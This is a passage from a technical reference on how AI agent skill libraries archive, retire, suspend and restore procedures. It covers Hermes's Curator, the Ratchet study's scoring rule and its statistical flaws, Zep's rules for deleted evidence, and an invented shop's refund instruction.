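- A user can pin a skill, which stops both the Curator and the agent from archiving or deleting it. The agent can still edit a pinned skill.
- The Curator skips any skill that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused.
- It does not archive a skill that has never been used until the skill is at least 14 days old.
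- By default it manages only skills that the agent wrote during its background reviews. The earlier version could not distinguish these from skills a user had written by hand, and managed both.
- A user can preview a run without changing anything.

Hermes can also use a language model to merge overlapping skills, but this step is now off by default because each run costs money and makes broad changes to the library. Before each run, Hermes saves a snapshot of all current skills, and the user can undo the whole run with one command.

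Hermes keeps archived skills indefinitely unless the user asks for a purge. It also keeps a ledger of changes to skills. Each entry records whether the Curator, the agent or the user made the change, what they did, and the files before and after, so a user can reverse one change without affecting the others. The ledger can be incomplete, because a change goes ahead even if Hermes fails to record it, and Hermes may drop the oldest entries once the ledger file exceeds 5 megabytes.

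These safeguards make mistakes easy to undo, and a small library is easier for an agent to search. But the Curator's timer tracks only use, so a harmful skill that the agent follows every week will never trigger it. The ledger records how a skill left the library, but not whether its advice was good.

### How a timer removes a vital instruction

Suppose the invented shop has an instruction for emergencies: "If provider A is down for an hour, stop all refunds and call the accounts department." The agent needs it about twice a year. If uses occur at random, at an average of *r* a year, the chance that the next one comes more than *d* days after the last is:

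chance = e^(−*r* × *d*/365)

| Average uses per year | Archived before the next use, 30-day timer | 90-day timer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 61% |
| 12 | 37% | 5% |
| 52 | 1% | Almost 0% |

The 30-day timer will probably have removed the emergency instruction by the time the agent next needs it. Even an instruction used once a month on average has more than a one-in-three chance of being removed between one use and the next. Restoring the emergency instruction takes one command, but someone first has to notice that it is missing, and the agent handling the emergency will have no sign that it ever existed.

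The design of Zep Agent Skills has a similar tension. It makes an exception for rarely used procedures by admitting skills after only one success, but Chalef and colleagues also describe a scheduled job that can retire these skills if agents don't use them. The job is therefore most likely to remove the rare procedures that the exception was meant to admit. GitHub Copilot's 28-day limit carries the same risk.

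Pinning solves the problem for instructions that someone has recognised as vital. A more general solution is to count how often the agent could have used an instruction but didn't, as well as the days since it was last used. If provider A has not been down since the last use, the instruction's disuse is not evidence about its value. If A has been down three times and the agent never opened the instruction, either the instruction's description is poor or the agent manages without it. A program could then flag the instruction for a person to review before archiving it.

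### Ratchet: withdrawal by score

The Ratchet system withdraws skills based on their results. *Ratchet* and its earlier workshop version, *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describe the same experiment, so they count as one study. *Ratchet* adds a second benchmark and a mathematical argument.

The main test used 100 short programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 did not solve reliably. The system learned from 60 of them, and the researchers measured progress on the other 40. For each problem, the model picked one skill or none and then wrote a solution. It also labelled its failures by type, and when at least three failures had the same cause, it wrote a skill to prevent them. Zhang and colleagues score each skill as follows:

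score = (successes − failures) / trials

The system retires a skill that has a score of −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. It also limits active skills to 50 and removes the lowest-scoring one to make room for a new one. Retirement only changes a skill's status, so its text and evidence remain available.

The researchers ran each version for 100 rounds, three times, and compared the average success rate in the last ten rounds with that in the first ten:

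| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +0.328 | 50 |
| Skills written but never used | +0.002 | 42 |
| No guidance on how to write skills | +0.187 | 50 |
| Limit of 100 active skills | +0.317 | 100 |
| Harsh retirement (20 trials, score of 0 or lower) | −0.019 | 2 |

The default version's success rate more than doubled, from 26% before it had any skills to 58% in the last ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues blame the harsh version's failure on decisions made with too little evidence. They call this "erosion", as opposed to "bloat", in which a library grows until bad skills crowd out good ones. They suggest using the share of tasks where the agent picks a skill as a warning sign. That share was 73% in the default version and 19% in the harsh one.

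The second benchmark, on repairing real software, is weaker evidence. The success rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds, but a peak is partly luck. On the programming problems, the version that never used its skills also peaked 9 points above its starting rate.

### What Ratchet's score measures

The following analysis is this reference's own.

The score does not account for how often the agent would have succeeded without the skill. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the tasks where it uses a skill, the score is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so a score of −0.10 means a success rate of 45%. Ratchet would therefore retire a skill that raises the success rate on some hard tasks from 25% to 40%, because its score is −0.20. It would keep a skill that lowers the success rate on easy tasks from 90% to 60%, because its score is +0.20.

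The rule would fail the shop in the same way. The original refund instruction, with three double payments in 30 uses after provider A's first software update, would have scored +0.80 even though it was losing the shop money. The score would also be lower for any skill that the agent tends to use on harder tasks, which is confounding by indication again.

The rule may still have worked reasonably well in the experiment, because the model solved about a quarter of the problems without skills, so a skill with a success rate above 45% was probably helping. But the rule can't be copied to tasks with a different baseline. A better rule would withhold the chosen skill at random in, say, one in five tasks, and retire it if the agent does worse with it than without it.

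The harsh version also changed two settings at once. It reduced the minimum number of trials from 100 to 20 and raised the required score from above −0.10 to above 0, which is a success rate above 50%. Suppose that three skills succeed in 40%, 50% and 60% of tasks where the agent would otherwise succeed in 25%. All three help. The chance that each is retired when it first reaches the minimum number of trials is:

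| Minimum trials and retirement score | 40% skill | 50% skill | 60% skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials, −0.10 (default) | 87% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 20 trials, −0.10 | 76% | 41% | 13% |
| 100 trials, 0 | 98% | 54% | 3% |
| 20 trials, 0 (harsh) | 87% | 59% | 24% |

The stricter score does more damage than the smaller sample to the skill that doubles the success rate to 50%, but less to the 60% skill. Either change could have helped to empty the library, and the experiment can't separate their effects because it never tested either change alone.

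The default version probably made some decisions on small samples too. In a typical run, the agent used skills about 7,200 times, one at a time, so at most 72 skills could have reached 100 trials. The system retired 89, so at least 17 must have had fewer trials. They were presumably removed to stay within the limit of 50 active skills, which has no stated minimum number of trials. A new skill that fails its first two tasks has a score of −1 and would be removed first. The default version still succeeded, so small samples may not fully explain the harsh version's failure.

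The study also ran no version without retirement, so it doesn't show how much the default form of retirement contributed to the gain. It does show that one severe form works badly.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that the success rate can't fall far below its level without skills. The argument assumes that the score is an unbiased estimate of a skill's gain over that level, which it isn't, because it leaves out the baseline. The margin of error is also too small. They calculate it for 100 trials with a 0.1% risk of error:

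margin = √(ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 100)) = 0.20

This formula applies to results between 0 and 1. Each trial in Ratchet's score counts as −1 or +1, a range twice as wide, so the margin is 0.39. This lowers the guaranteed floor from 0.35 below the baseline to 0.54 below it. With a baseline of 26%, even the original floor is below zero, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose and that retirement in Ratchet is based on correlation, not causation.

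### A lower bar for suspension than for deletion

A suspension takes an instruction out of use until someone has reviewed it, so it is easier to reverse than a deletion. The case for suspending on weaker evidence rests on the costs of being wrong. In the invented shop, each use of the original refund instruction saves 2 euros if provider A's system works as before. If A has changed it so that one resend in ten causes a double payment, each use loses 6 euros on average. If *q* is the probability that A has made the change, suspension pays off when:

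6*q* > 2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 25%

The shop should therefore suspend the instruction even while it thinks A has probably not changed anything. Deleting the text and its evidence would add no protection and would destroy the record a reviewer needs. Deletion makes sense mainly when the record itself is a problem, for example because it contains a password or a customer's personal data.

A low bar for suspension has drawbacks, however. A suspended instruction produces no new results that could justify restoring it, so the suspension becomes permanent unless someone reviews it. Ratchet's harsh version changed only the status of its skills and kept all the evidence, but it still ended with two active skills. A low bar also makes a library easier to sabotage, since an attacker could disable a good instruction by submitting a few false reports of harm.

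Suspending an instruction can also be dangerous. Norton and Chambers warn that stopping a health practice too quickly or too slowly can do harm. If a program suspended the instruction "pass a timed-out refund to a person" because of one complaint about delays, the agent might go back to resending refunds.

Requiring less evidence to suspend an instruction is still the better policy when the instruction tells an agent to do something risky, provided that each suspension has a named reviewer, a deadline and a safe fallback. For instructions that restrict an agent, the shop should require strong evidence even for a suspension. Staged tests can supply the results that a suspended instruction no longer produces.

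### When someone deletes the evidence

An instruction can also lose its support without any sign that its advice is wrong. For example, a customer might ask the shop to erase their data, including the trace of their refund. Zep suspends every skill that cites a deleted trace, and does the same when someone deletes a single event. It then schedules repairs to those skills, and a background job removes the deleted content. Zep also leaves deleted sources out of the history its models use to draft new changes.

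This rule protects privacy well. A skill may contain details from its source that the scanners missed, and suspending the skill stops agents from spreading them during the repair. It also stops agents from using a skill whose citation nobody can check.

But the procedure itself hasn't become less true. Suppose the refund instruction is based on four verified tickets and one of the customers asks for erasure. The other three tickets still support it, and Zep's starting estimate for the search weight would fall only from 0.80 to 0.75. However, no agent can find the instruction until the repair is complete. This costs 2 euros per ticket for the refund instruction, but the delay could be serious for the emergency instruction. For vital instructions, the shop could reduce the problem by having a person write a fallback that cites no customer's trace. If an instruction loses its only source, the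 shop needs new evidence, such as a staged test.

By contrast, when a user purges an archived skill, Hermes first stores a recoverable copy in the ledger. The copy helps if the purge was a mistake, but the purge doesn't immediately erase any personal data in the skill. A company that uses such a system needs a separate procedure for erasure requests.

### Archiving the refund instruction

In the invented shop, provider A now releases new software for sending refunds. If a request times out, the software automatically resends it after one minute with the same reference number, and A permanently guarantees to pay only one refund per reference number. The agent no longer needs to resend anything.

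Version 2 of the instruction worked well the day before, but it could now cause customers to be refunded twice. After 30 seconds, the agent would look up the refund, find no record and send a new request with a new number. Half a minute later, the software would repeat the original request, and A would pay both. In the original example, 90 out of 100 timed-out requests never reached the provider, so all 90 of those customers could now receive two payments.

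The shop therefore suspends version 2 before it installs the software and has a person handle timeouts in the meantime. An engineer stages 120 timeouts on A's test system, and each ends with exactly one payment. By the rule of three, the upper limit for double payments is 2.5%. The shop then archives the instruction with this record:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Refund timeouts, version 2 |
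| Status | Archived on 1 June; agents can't search for it or read it |
| Ground | The world has changed |
| Reason | A's software now repeats timed-out refunds safely; a second request from the agent could pay the customer twice |
| Evidence | A's release notes; 120 staged timeouts with one payment each |
| Replaced by | "If a refund times out, do not send it again. If it is still unpaid after an hour, pass the ticket to a person." |
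| Related instructions | Keep the explanation of A's status codes, which the replacement needs |
| Copies | One in the wholesale team's library, archived the same day |
| Older traces | Marked "before A's automatic retries" |
| Restore only if | The shop returns to the old software and version 2 passes its tests again |

The mark on the older traces prevents the agent from learning the same instruction again. Those traces contain many successful resends, and a model that reads them without knowing about the new software could draft "look it up, then resend" a second time. Zep reduces this risk by not offering a trace to later drafting runs once an admitted skill has cited it. The shop still needs the mark because a successful trace that no skill has cited can remain available.

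The condition for restoring the instruction matters because some systems bring skills back easily. Hermes's restore command returns an archived skill directly to active use. That is convenient for a skill that a timer removed too early, but version 2 should have to go through admission again, with new tests on the software the shop is using by then.
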